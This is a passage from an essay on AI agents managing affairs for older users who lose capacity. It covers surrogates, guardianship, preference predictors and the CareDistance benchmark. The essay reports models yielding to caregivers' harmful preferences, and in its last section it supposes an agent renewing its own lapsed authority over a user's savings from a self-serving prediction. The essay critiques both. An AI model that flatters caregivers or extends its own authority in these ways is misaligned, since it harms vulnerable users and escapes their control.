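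On the committee's reading, the agent's authority would come from Ruth for as long as she lived. Even if a doctor found that she lacked capacity, control would not pass to Daniel. The agent could only ask him and Maureen to help it work out what Ruth wants. On the critics' reading, Daniel would at some point authorize the agent in his own name and be responsible for the result.

The critics seem right about delirium and late dementia, when someone else will make the decision whatever the legal term for it. The committee is more persuasive about the years before that, when a company might find it convenient to hand over the whole account as soon as a doctor's letter arrives. On either view, the agent's log should record who actually chose. An entry reading "approved" would not show whether Ruth picked the blue coat after Maureen read her the options or Daniel picked it because she likes blue.

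In British Columbia, the help a person can legally arrange depends on their mental capacity. Someone with more capacity can use a section 9 representation agreement to appoint a representative who can make very serious health decisions, including refusing life-saving treatment. A section 7 agreement is for someone with less capacity who can still make some decisions with support. It can cover personal care, health care and routine finances, but not refusing life-saving treatment.

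A law like this could help Ruth in her early eighties. She might be unable to judge what software does with her savings but still know that she trusts Maureen. If she could still appoint Maureen to handle routine finances, Maureen could reauthorize the rent, though probably not a new investment. However, the lower threshold also makes it easier for a dishonest relative to obtain a signature.

### Attorneys, default surrogates and guardians

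If Ruth can't decide even with help, the agent should turn to the person she appointed. *When advance directives clash with family consent*, a proposal for end-of-life decisions in China and Korea, explains that an appointed proxy should outrank family members because a patient's choice is better evidence of her will than kinship, and because it reduces the conflicts of interest that arise when relatives decide by default. The agent should confirm the appointment with the office that registers it, where there is one, because Daniel could upload an old or altered form.

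Sometimes the power covers only money or only health. In British Columbia an attorney deals only with financial and legal matters, and health decisions need a representative. England also has separate lasting powers of attorney for the two. Separate powers let Ruth trust her son with her bank account and her friend with her treatment, and can stop the person who will inherit her money from also deciding how much care she gets. Many families prefer to combine them. *Medical certification of incapacity in guardianship applications* examined 183 Scottish applications, and 57.4% were for both welfare and financial powers.

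An AI agent can easily mix up authority over health with authority over money. If Ruth's doctor changes her tablets, the next order involves both a treatment decision and a payment. Suppose Maureen has power over Ruth's health decisions and Daniel has power over her money. The agent should ask Maureen about the new medicine and pay for it under Daniel's authority. Daniel shouldn't be able to veto a treatment by refusing to spend £12, so he should approve a medicine budget in advance. He also can't use his power over Ruth's money to renew his own access to her test results.

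If nobody holds a power, some laws name a default surrogate. British Columbia's list is, in order, spouse, children, parents, siblings, more distant relatives, close friends and in-laws. The first suitable person on the list can make a specific health decision at a specific time. As a default surrogate, Daniel could agree to a new medication this week, but he couldn't give the agent standing permission to accept whatever the pharmacy suggests next year. He would also have no authority over her savings.

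A guardian, whom English law calls a deputy, gets authority from a court. According to MHECN, a network of health care ethics committees in Maryland, a court there can let a guardian of the property pay bills, sell a house or buy an annuity. MHECN describes a proposal to add access to financial records to that list. An agent therefore shouldn't give a guardian access to the user's bank history merely because of that title. It needs the court order, with each power entered separately, along with any end date.

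### Access without authority

Most people who help an older user will probably not have been formally appointed. Okoye (2026) reports on 409 older patients in 11 Italian hospitals, 63.1% of whom needed daily help. Only 8.8% had a legal guardian. Some of the others could no doubt still decide for themselves, but families clearly do a lot without a court's involvement.

Bennett and colleagues report that many people with early dementia who live at home give a relative or friend their internet banking details, and the two manage the money together informally. This is often sensible, though it carries a risk of misuse. If Ruth shared her login with Daniel in this way, an AI agent would record his approvals as hers and count his quick, accurate answers as signs that she was well.

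Locking Daniel out could leave Ruth worse off. Bennett and colleagues warn that if iris scans replaced passwords, people who rely on informal help might be pressured to sign a power of attorney, or end up under guardianship. The agent could instead offer Daniel a helper login, so that he could see the bills and prepare payments under his own name for Ruth to approve. Once she can no longer approve them, he needs formal legal authority, which he doesn't gain just by having helped her for years.

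The company could technically renew any grant, but it has a conflict of interest because it earns money while the agent runs. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* (Chattopadhyay, Karel and Wendler, 2026) examines a harsher version of this conflict. Wardens and guards often take part in medical decisions for prisoners who lack capacity, and the paper concludes that they frequently lack the qualities of an effective surrogate. A software company has far less power over Ruth than a prison has over a prisoner, but it also controls a service she depends on, has its own interests, and knows her mainly through her account. It can keep paying the rent under her directive, because she gave that instruction herself, but it can't write a new directive for her.

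The agent might know Ruth's habits better than anyone at the company does. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train a prototype, ACPAgent, as their proxy in planning future medical care. The study reported 86.7% agreement with the prototype. Those participants could tell the researchers when it was wrong, which Ruth could not do once she had lost capacity. A good prediction of her wishes may be useful evidence for Maureen or Daniel, but the agent shouldn't use it to extend its own authority.

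### When a caregiver wants the wrong thing

Even if the agent can't approve its own work, it will take requests from people who can, and some of those requests will be bad for the user. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, by Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, introduces CareDistance, a benchmark released in October 2026 that measures how AI models giving medical advice respond to such requests. It has 450 invented cases, 150 each about older people, children and animals. A language model wrote the cases from clinical guidelines and similar sources and gave each one a recommended action and a worse alternative. Another model played the caregiver, and the model being tested advised it as a doctor or vet for up to five turns.

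The researchers tested six models on all three groups, and a seventh, Muse Spark 1.3, only on the cases about older people and children. When the caregiver expressed no preference, the first reply was appropriate in 88% to 96% of cases for five of the six models, and in 74% for Qwen 3 8B. Of the cases that began with an appropriate reply, the table shows the share in which the model gave inappropriate advice within five turns.

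| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver prefers the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Much of the inappropriate advice came early. When the caregiver preferred the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 had given such advice in 7% of these cases after one reply and in 42% after two.

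For 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient asking about her own care with an adult child asking on her behalf. Averaged over all seven models, inappropriate advice rose from 15.2% to 44.7% when the child preferred the worse option, and from 14.5% to 45.3% when the patient did. The models gave way about as often to someone choosing for another person as to someone choosing for herself. Ruth may decline a treatment for reasons no guideline considers, and her doctor should respect that if she has capacity. The two cases are morally different because Daniel has no equivalent right to choose worse treatment for his mother.

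The models also rarely asked what the patient wanted. The researchers examined one late reply from each conversation with an adult child. The model asked about the patient's wishes, or recommended checking them, in 2.4% of these replies when the child stated no preference and in 14.1% when the child wanted the worse option.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because a language model graded the replies. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations. In those that allowed a direct comparison, a preference for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 17 in the other's, compared with 47 in the language model's. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than the simulated ones, who kept pressing for what they wanted.

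CareDistance tested advice, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would carry out a harmful request. That might happen less often than bad advice, because the bank or pharmacy can refuse an order the agent tries to place. But each mistake could do more harm, because a caregiver can reconsider bad advice before following it, while an agent may already have sent the order. The benchmark also contains no decisions about rent or savings, and it didn't test whether a model can distinguish an attorney from a relative who has no authority.

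Better instructions help somewhat. In the cases about children, telling Claude Sonnet 5 to put the patient first cut its failures from 64.8% to 48.4% when the caregiver preferred the worse option, but the improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol was too small to distinguish from chance. It would be safer not to let the model decide who has authority. If Daniel's power doesn't cover medicines, a fixed rule should reject his change to Ruth's tablets, however reasonable he makes it sound. The agent should also show him what Ruth has said on the subject before it accepts any decision from him, since a model will rarely raise it unprompted.

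### Limiting misuse by surrogates

A fixed rule won't catch a surrogate who misuses valid authority. Suppose Daniel holds a power of attorney over Ruth's money and tells the agent to pay him £400 a month for "care costs". He may be buying her groceries and driving her to appointments, or taking her savings for himself. The instruction looks the same in both cases, and Ruth may no longer be able to tell which is happening.

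A ban on all payments to Daniel would make it hard for an honest son to help. The agent could repay him up to, for example, £100 a month against receipts, if his power of attorney allows it, and hold anything larger until Maureen or another independent person has reviewed it. The same restriction should cover gifts, loans, changes to who inherits an account, and any permission that gives Daniel more of Ruth's data. Matching account details would catch a direct transfer to Daniel but not one to a friend's company, so Maureen should also get a list of every new payee.

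Maureen can only help if the notices reach her. A surrogate who can change the contact list could remove her when he starts stealing, so the agent should tell her about any such attempt and keep notifying her until someone independent has reviewed it. The log should record who approved each action, under which power, and what Ruth said about it if anyone asked her. Daniel should be able to add an explanation but not delete an entry. Ruth will lose some privacy, because Maureen will learn what she spends. Maureen may also misjudge a good decision, so she should be able to question a payment but not redirect it.

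A surrogate's instructions to the agent should also expire. People who apply for authority over someone else often want it without a time limit, as they did in 45.4% of the Scottish guardianship applications. Daniel's power of attorney may last for the rest of Ruth's life, but the permissions he gives the agent under it could still end each year unless he reviews them. The agent should keep handling the rent and the tablets for a short time after the deadline and warn both him and Maureen, so that Ruth doesn't suffer because he forgot.

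Ruth needs a way to object that doesn't go through Daniel. She could say "I don't want this" to the agent, press a button or ring a number, and he should not be able to switch any of these off. She may be right about her son even if she lacks capacity. Her objection should go to Maureen, and the agent should hold any payment that benefits Daniel while Maureen looks into it.

Some disputes will be too serious for a friend to settle. *When advance directives clash with family consent* would require an ethics consultation if a proxy disagrees with the family, departs from the patient's known values or has doubtful authority. A committee funded by a software company might favour keeping the customer, so the company would do better to give Ruth and Maureen the log and the contact details of a public body. In British Columbia, for example, the Public Guardian and Trustee protects the interests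 of adults who need help with their affairs and can oversee court-appointed guardians.

### Users who have nobody

Some users have no one like Daniel or Maureen who could reauthorize the agent. The American Geriatrics Society calls an older adult "unrepresented" if she can't make medical decisions and has neither an advance directive nor a surrogate. I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025) gives an estimate of 70,000 to 330,000 such people in the United States. The estimate doesn't count people who lack only someone to manage their money.

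A court may appoint a stranger as guardian. Kornicki (2026), in *THE HOSPITAL PIPELINE*, summarises a November 2026 study of patients over 60 for whom the University of Michigan's hospital sought guardians between 2019 and 2024. Of the 211 who lived long enough to get a guardian, nearly half got a professional, and the rest got someone they knew. They had spent an average of a month in hospital before the hospital petitioned the court. Nearly all had come from their own homes, and 20% returned there. Two-thirds of the guardianships began as temporary, and a quarter were permanent from the start.

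Kornicki, who campaigns against guardianship abuse, blames the system for how few people returned home. The system may be partly to blame, but people who need a guardian after a month in hospital are often too ill to live alone, and these figures can't separate the two causes. They do show that having a family isn't always enough. Michigan gives spouses and adult children no automatic right to make medical decisions. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* reports that the researchers urge adults to name a decision-maker in advance.

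Applying for guardianship can do harm before a guardian is appointed. *current state assessment of the inpatient guardianship process* concludes that patients who need an application have prolonged, expensive and harmful hospital stays. Applicants may also have their own motives. In many of the cases that the Chicago Tribune investigated, guardianship made it easier for hospitals to discharge patients to poor-quality nursing homes, sometimes over relatives' objections. An AI company could similarly want a guardian appointed to sign for a lapsed account, so it should report a problem to public services and let them judge whether the user needs a guardian.

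Many users may not need a guardian. Common Ground's *Bay County reduces adult guardianships by 45%* describes a Michigan programme that looks for alternatives when someone files a guardianship petition. Local officials attributed much of the reduction to one worker's long-standing local relationships and a manageable caseload, so a large city might not achieve the same result. For medical decisions, the American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) calls for institutional committees to weigh all the available evidence about the patient and take steps against bias. Such a committee could advise on what an isolated user would want from her agent, but it would have no power over her bank account.

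If Ruth had nobody, it would be best to arrange for someone while she was well. At her yearly review, the agent could ask whether she wanted to appoint a solicitor or have a charity find a volunteer to receive the agent's notices. If she lost capacity before doing either, the agent should pay the rent and order the tablets for as long as her directive allows, tell the local adult care service, and start nothing new. If a court had to step in, an order limited to her rent and bills would restrict her much less than full guardianship.

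### When Ruth comes home from hospital

Ruth's delirium is a good test of these rules because her loss of capacity is temporary. Suppose she has made Daniel her attorney for money but has appointed nobody for health. She goes into hospital with an infection on 3 May. Two days later a doctor writes that she can't currently make decisions about her money or her medicines, and her directive takes effect.

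Hirschel and Smetanka (2022) point out that hospitals often assess capacity soon after admission, on what may be the patient's worst day, when an infection, dehydration or medication has temporarily impaired it. The letter should therefore give the cause of her impairment and say that she may recover. Under her directive, the letter expires on 5 June unless a doctor renews it. By 20 May she is thinking clearly again, and she goes home on 22 May.

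| What happened while she was ill | What the agent does on her return |
|---|---|
| It paid her rent under the directive | Includes the payment in its report |
| Daniel approved £640 for bathroom grab rails, above the directive's £200 limit, using his power of attorney | Shows her the bill and his reason; the payment stands |
| Daniel booked a cleaner at £40 every Friday | Keeps the next visit, then cancels the rest unless she wants them |
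| Daniel scheduled a £6,000 transfer to a fixed-term account for June | Cancels it unless she approves it |
| Daniel asked for her test results, and the agent refused because his power covers only money | Asks whether she wants to share them |
| Ruth typed that Daniel was a thief and must be told nothing | Shows her the message in private and asks whether she meant it |

Daniel acted within his power when he bought the grab rails, so Ruth's recovery doesn't undo the purchase. The transfer hasn't happened yet, and she can now decide about it herself. She should see her message about Daniel when he isn't in the room, because although it was probably a symptom, it could have been true.

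Ruth can get control back before 5 June. Her directive applies only to decisions she can't make, so the agent should start asking her again as soon as she can answer. It might begin with the rent, at a time of day when she is usually clear. If she can say roughly what she pays and what would happen if she stopped, she regains control of the rent. The agent could ask about her savings the next day. The company accepted a short letter as grounds for reducing her control, so it can't fairly demand a full report from the memory clinic before restoring it.

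Daniel's power of attorney remains valid when Ruth recovers. In England, he could keep using it to manage her money with her permission, or she could revoke it. But the agent should end the permissions he gave it during her illness and return him to his previous access. If he has been using her password, she needs a new one. The agent should then go through the full list with her over several short sessions, with Maureen there if Ruth wants her.

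She may recover only partly. If she can understand the decisions about the rent and the cleaner but not the £6,000 transfer, she should make the first two herself from now on. Daniel can decide about the transfer as her attorney, and the agent should check her understanding again in a month.

A court order would make this much slower. If the hospital had obtained a guardian for Ruth in mid-May, the agent couldn't have returned control of anything the order covered just because she was better. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline*, which concerns young people with significant disabilities, describes ending a guardianship as a long, difficult process that often leaves the person under a partial one. Ruth would have to ask the court to end or narrow the order, and she could bring the agent's record of her decisions since coming home.

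## Substituted judgment: deciding as the user would have decided

When Daniel approved £640 for Ruth's grab rails, his power of attorney allowed him to decide but didn't specify how. He could have chosen what his mother would have chosen if she had been well, which is called substituted judgment, or what would be best for her, which is called acting in her best interests. These may differ, since Ruth might have refused the rails because she hated how they looked, even though they make a fall less likely. Researchers are now building software to work out what patients would have chosen, and an AI agent with years of Ruth's messages and receipts could try to do the same for her.

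### What the standard asks and what it claims

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits substituted judgment into a factual question and a moral claim. The factual question is what the person would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity. The moral claim is that the right decision is the one she would have made. Daniel could be certain that Ruth would have refused the rails and still reject the moral claim, because he thinks sparing her a broken hip matters more.

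It is hard to work out what Ruth would have decided, because Daniel has to imagine a clear-headed Ruth who knows that she is now unsteady and has dementia. Her past choices are evidence about what this Ruth would want, but she made them under different conditions. She would have laughed at the idea of grab rails at 74, when she had good balance.

The scoping review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines the best-interests standard as requiring a surrogate to choose the option that does most for the person's overall well-being. The person's preferences determine the decision under substituted judgment, but under best interests they are only one part of what is good for her. English law uses best interests, but section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes,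 feelings, beliefs and values. The American Uniform Power of Attorney Act combines the two standards in the duties it places on attorneys.

Medical ethicists usually rank the evidence in a similar way. According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), a surrogate should first follow what the patient said she wanted, ideally in an advance directive. If she didn't say, he should use her values and past choices to work out what she would probably have wanted. He should decide by her best interests only if she never had capacity or nobody knows enough about her to judge what she would have wanted.

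### How often human surrogates guess right

The best-known figure for surrogates' accuracy, 68%, comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites the review for the claim that accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives, but the figure is better understood as an average than as an upper limit.

The review covered hypothetical treatment decisions. In such studies, a patient who still has capacity says whether she would want a treatment in an imagined situation, her surrogate separately predicts her answer, and the researchers count the matches. If the answer is yes or no, random guesses would match about half the time. Surrogates do better than that, so they know something about what patients want, but they still get about one decision in three wrong.

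A test like this doesn't measure how accurate surrogates are in real cases, where they can see the patient's condition and talk to her doctors. It also counts every mismatch equally, whether the patient felt strongly or was nearly indifferent. Accuracy also depends on the kind of decision. Wilkinson and colleagues cite another study in which surrogates were right only a little over half the time when predicting whether patients would take part in research. We shouldn't assume that Daniel would correctly predict 68% of Ruth's purchases, or 68% of her decisions about who may see her medical record.

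### From population surveys to a model of one person

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool, the Patient Preference Predictor, to improve on these guesses. Researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health and values, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A model would learn how treatment preferences relate to these characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her details and get the probability that someone like her would want a given treatment.

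Rid and Wendler suggested three roles for the prediction. It could help doctors and surrogates discuss the decision. It could be a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which doctors would follow unless they had compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

Critics objected that a decision about one patient shouldn't rest on what other people want. Knowing that 70% of women like Ruth would refuse grab rails doesn't tell doctors what her own reasons are. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version built around the individual. It would use a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questions about imagined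 treatments. Doctors could then ask the model what she would have chosen.

A preference predictor is any statistical or language model that estimates what a person would have decided. Rid and Wendler are among those who proposed the personalized version, so the two ideas are less opposed than they may sound. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet completed a detailed prototype of their own. They point instead to one that uses different machine-learning methods and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, about the same as a human surrogate's. Two of its developers had earlier criticised the proposal.

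### ACPAgent: 75 decisions about resuscitation

ACPAgent, the prototype that Sim and colleagues built in Singapore, is a simpler kind of personalized predictor. It adds the user's answers to the instructions given to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without fine-tuning. The 15 participants were aged 41 to 68. Each first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

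They then worked through five imagined situations in which their heart might stop. In each one, they recorded whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They then told the agent whether they agreed and what it had missed, which it used in the next round.

Fifteen participants each considered five situations, making 75 decisions in total. The reported 86.7% agreement means participants accepted the agent's recommendation in 65 of them, but in nine of those 65 they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched participants' initial choices in only 56 of the 75 cases, or 74.7%.

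For comparison, the last column of the table shows how well a crude rule would have done without any knowledge of the participants. The rule assumes that everyone wanted CPR in the first two situations, which had a better outlook, and that nobody wanted it in the other three, which involved advanced decline.

| Situation | People who wanted CPR, out of 15 | Choices ACPAgent matched | Choices the crude rule matches |
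|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden but treatable illness | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, still fairly well | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| In a nursing home, with costs mounting | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, family in disagreement | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total, out of 75** | **32** | **56** | **53** |

With all the personal information, the agent predicted three more decisions correctly than the crude rule did. It did better where people were most divided, which is where a personalized predictor should help, but it lost most of that advantage on the chemotherapy case. With so few people, the overall difference could easily be chance.

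The nine changes of mind may be the more important result. Perhaps the agent's reasons helped people see what they really wanted. But Kenny Choo, who led the team, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that high agreement can also occur because people give in, because they trust a machine too readily, or because the model is simply agreeable. He would not treat the 86.7% as a measure of success. A Singapore project developing a predictor based on Earp and colleagues' idea presents the figure as an early result without that warning (NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*).

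### Learning from a few past choices

Two other studies suggest that the method of personalization matters a lot. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate a donated kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples predicted 82.4% of choices when people had to pick one patient, and 76.1% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by contrast, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. An AI agent that adds a few of Ruth's past decisions to its instructions may therefore sound personalized without predicting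 her choices any better.

### What nobody has tested

None of these tests shows whether a predictor works for someone who has lost capacity. Researchers need participants who can say what the right answer is, which rules out the people the tool is for. As a closer test, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older information, compare them with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if she recovers, ask her again. Even then, the illness may have changed her mind, so her later answer wouldn't prove what she would have said before she became ill.

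Imagined decisions cause a second difficulty, because people often can't foresee how they will feel about a treatment until they need it. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that validation is circular if researchers use people's forecasts both to train a model and to check it. Suppose Ruth says at 74 that she could never bear to live in a care home, but would in fact have settled in happily. A model that repeats her forecast would be counted as accurate even though it was wrong about how she would feel.

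Wilkinson and colleagues describe a proposed remedy, a "digital life model", which would add evidence about how similar people responded when they reached the situation. The model would then rely partly on other people's preferences, which personalization was meant to avoid.

### Prediction and consent

Funer and Hempeler argue that following a predictor, even one that was almost always right, would respect a person less than following her directive. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". When Ruth writes that her agent may pay the rent, she makes a decision, just as signing a lease does more than show that she likes the flat. Even if a shop is 99% sure that she will buy another blue coat, it can't charge her card until she does.

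Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy means more than satisfying preferences, but think respect comes in degrees. They consider a directive best. Without one, they think a prediction based on the patient's own words is better than a relative's guess or no information.

This is a good reply in medicine, where doctors can't avoid the decision. If an unconscious patient's heart stops, they must either attempt CPR or let her die, and she can consent to neither. An AI agent is rarely in that position. It can hold off on buying the coat and ask Maureen in the morning. So the case for acting on a prediction is weaker for most of what an agent does, and strongest for things like paying the rent, where doing nothing does harm.

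Doctors and families could also find it hard to go against an accurate predictor. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a 2024 Bioethics Today editorial, raises the concern that they might feel morally or even legally obliged to follow it, and lose the freedom to do what they think is best for the patient. Using the prediction only to help people discuss the decision reduces this danger, although they may still give it more weight than the predictor's designers intended.

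### Misleading data and unequal accuracy

The data used for a personalized prediction may misrepresent the person. Critics of Earp and colleagues point out that people use social media to present themselves as they want to be seen. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this for their families when they write advance directives, for instance by exaggerating their religious faith. They would let each person choose in advance which sources the model may use, and would add interviews and medical records to the person's social media posts.

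An AI agent's records can mislead in other ways. Ruth may look at cruises every evening because she enjoys the pictures, without wanting to go on one. The cat food on her account may be for a neighbour's cat. Asking her while she is well would correct many of these errors, but only if someone notices them first.

Medical records also often contain little about the preferences of marginalized patients, as *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order telling doctors not to resuscitate them, which reflects both cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained on these orders can't easily distinguish a patient who wants CPR from one who fears that signing the form will lead doctors to neglect her.

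A good overall score can hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. If a predictor is right for 80% of 900 people and 50% of another 100, its overall accuracy is 77%, although it does no better than a coin toss for the smaller group. Unequal accuracy is a reason to publish results for each group and to withhold predictions where the predictor performs badly. It isn't by itself a reason to prefer human surrogates, who may also do better for some groups than for others. Equal accuracy would still not help someone who thinks her family should make such decisions together, because the model predicts only her individual preferences.

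### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) uses a dilemma to argue against the personalized predictor. If the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read that evidence themselves. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data, so its prediction is based on other people even though it appears to reflect her own wishes.

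Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose she had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than living like that. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its prediction would leave out when she made the remark, whom she told and that the conversation was serious. Now suppose that she spent most of her life defending her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, then privately began to doubt it without telling her family. The model's output would probably reflect her older view because that view appears more often in the data.

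Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find statements in Alice's records that bear on the decision and quote them with the date, the source and a link, sorted by which side they support. Her family and doctors would weigh the statements.

When something important is at stake, it seems better for an AI agent to show what the user has said than to predict what she would decide. If Daniel has to decide whether to move his mother's savings, he would learn more from an email in which she explained why she wanted the money kept within reach than from a message saying she would probably decline. He could also notice that she wrote the email the week her boiler broke, which may have influenced what she wanted.

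The dilemma is less convincing for small, repeated choices. Ruth may never have said what kind of tea she likes, but 200 orders for the same brand are strong evidence about her, not about other people. A single receipt is weak evidence and nobody wants to read all 200, so a summary or a simple prediction is useful. It should include the number of orders it is based on, so that a reader knows whether there were 200 or two.

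Retrieval has drawbacks too. It shows relatives the patient's exact words, and a search for her views on treatment could turn up an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that someone impartial and bound by confidentiality could review the results first. Retrieval also gives the family no answer when the patient's statements conflict. Marchegiani rightly counts this as a strength because the conflict is real, but relatives who must decide quickly may not see it that way.

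The philosopher Marco Annoni's objection to predictors could also apply here. Annoni holds that respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, and a remark in a chat usually isn't such an act. Marchegiani replies that it sometimes is, as when a patient talks something through with a friend and reaches a firm decision, and that a search tool can find those cases.

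### Using predictions for best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest avoiding much of this argument by using predictors for best-interests decisions. They grant, for the sake of argument, a very strong version of the complaint that predictors rely on impersonal information. That complaint has most force against substituted judgment, which is supposed to follow one person's own values. When doctors know nothing about a patient and must decide what would be best for her, they can properly use information about other people. Weissglass and colleagues think predictors could make such decisions, which they note are common in intensive care, quicker, more accurate and more consistent. Developers could also test how well the technology works in this less controversial setting.

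The proposal is most persuasive for a patient who arrives unconscious and alone. It is less persuasive for Ruth, because many people know her values, and those values count under best interests too. Accuracy is also harder to define for best interests. Researchers can test substituted judgment by comparing the prediction with what a capable person says she wants, but there is no agreed standard for what is best for someone.

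An AI agent would be well suited to the more modest task of giving Daniel data on how often people with Ruth's balance problems fall, and how many were glad to have grab rails a year later. This data would help him under either standard, but he would still have to decide whether Ruth resembles those people.

### Tea, heating and a winter coat

Ruth's directive lets her agent spend up to £200 a month on things other than the rent and her tablets, but it doesn't specify what to buy. Somebody has to decide, and the two standards sometimes lead to different choices.

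| Decision | Evidence about Ruth | Substituted judgment | Best interests, judged only by health and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tea to buy | The same cheap brand for eight years | The same brand | Any tea she enjoys |
| A winter coat | Always wears blue, never spends over £80 | A blue coat for under £80 | The warmest coat she can afford |
| Heating at night | Always turned it off to save money | Unclear | Leave it on |
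| Flowers for Maureen's birthday | Sent them every June | Send them | Keep the money |

It is unclear how Ruth would want the heating set, because she formed her habit when a cold bedroom was merely unpleasant. The standard is what she would choose if she understood that the cold could now make her seriously ill, and her old bills don't show that. An agent that simply continued her habits would be mistaking her past behaviour for her judgment.

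The prediction about the flowers is probably correct, but Ruth's directive includes the instruction "make no gifts", and an explicit instruction takes priority over an inference. She may regret not having made an exception for Maureen, but the agent has no authority to make one on her behalf. It can use a prediction to choose between blue and brown coats within a budget that Ruth approved, but not to spend money on something she ruled out.

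Everyday choices have a big advantage over decisions about CPR because an agent could test its predictions on real ones. While Ruth has capacity, it could save a guess before each question it asks her, then compare the guess with her answer. After a year, it might have hundreds of results showing that it is usually right about groceries and often wrong about presents. It would have to hide each guess until she had answered, since nine ACPAgent decisions show how easily a recommendation can sway people. The results would also become less reliable as her circumstances changed after she gave her answers.

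Small errors add up when an agent acts every day. In the earlier example, Ruth's agent did six new, large or hard-to-undo things a week. If it predicted her decisions only as well as ACPAgent matched people's first choices about CPR, it would get one or two of those six wrong every week. Maureen can send back a brown coat bought by mistake, but money paid to a stranger may be gone. The agent should therefore need a person's approval for such a payment, however confident its prediction is.

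### When an agent predicts that it should stay in charge

The most tempting prediction for an agent to make is about itself. Suppose the authority Ruth gave an agent over her savings has lapsed, and she can no longer renew it. The agent uses its model of her to predict, with 95% confidence, that she would have wanted it to carry on, so it does.

This reasoning is circular even if the prediction is true. The agent gets its authority over Ruth's savings by deciding to treat its own prediction as her consent. But that decision is itself an exercise of authority over her affairs, and nobody has given the agent that authority. A bank would likewise turn away a neighbour who was sure that Ruth would want him to manage her money, even if he was right.

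The evidence is circular too. The agent's best reason for thinking that she wanted it is that she never cancelled it. To see how this goes wrong, suppose that when she set it up there was an even chance that it would suit her. Suppose also that she would never cancel an agent that suited her, but in any year had a 60% chance of cancelling one that didn't. These numbers are invented. After n years without a cancellation, the probability that it suits her is:

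**1 / (1 + 0.4ⁿ)**

That gives 71% after one year and 94% after three. Suppose that at the end of the third year she forgets that the agent exists. She then won't cancel it whether it suits her or not, so her silence is no longer evidence of approval and the probability should stay at 94%. An agent that kept counting her silence as evidence would reach 99.6% after six years, even though she could not have disapproved during the last three. Each renewal would also add another year of silence to support the next one.

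The agent also helped write the rest of the record. It worded the questions Ruth said yes to, chose what to save in its notes about her, and explained its own usefulness for years. Choo similarly warns, in discussing ACPAgent, that a system that supplies the words for someone's values may also shape those values. If Ruth once told the agent that it gave her "peace of mind", the phrase may have come from its own monthly report.

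Having another company run the predictor would improve the evidence, since that company would have less reason to favour renewal and could ignore data from after Ruth lost the ability to cancel. But someone with the authority to act on the prediction, such as Daniel under his power of attorney, would still have to decide. He should see what Ruth said about keeping the agent, with dates, before he sees any predicted percentage.

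Ruth could remove part of the circularity by writing in advance that, if she loses capacity, a predictor may determine whether the agent continues. The predictor's authority would then come from her own instruction. This would be a considerable risk, because the evidence would still have the same faults and she would no longer be able to spot them. She could reduce the risk by limiting the clause to small jobs, requiring an independent predictor and letting Maureen veto the result.

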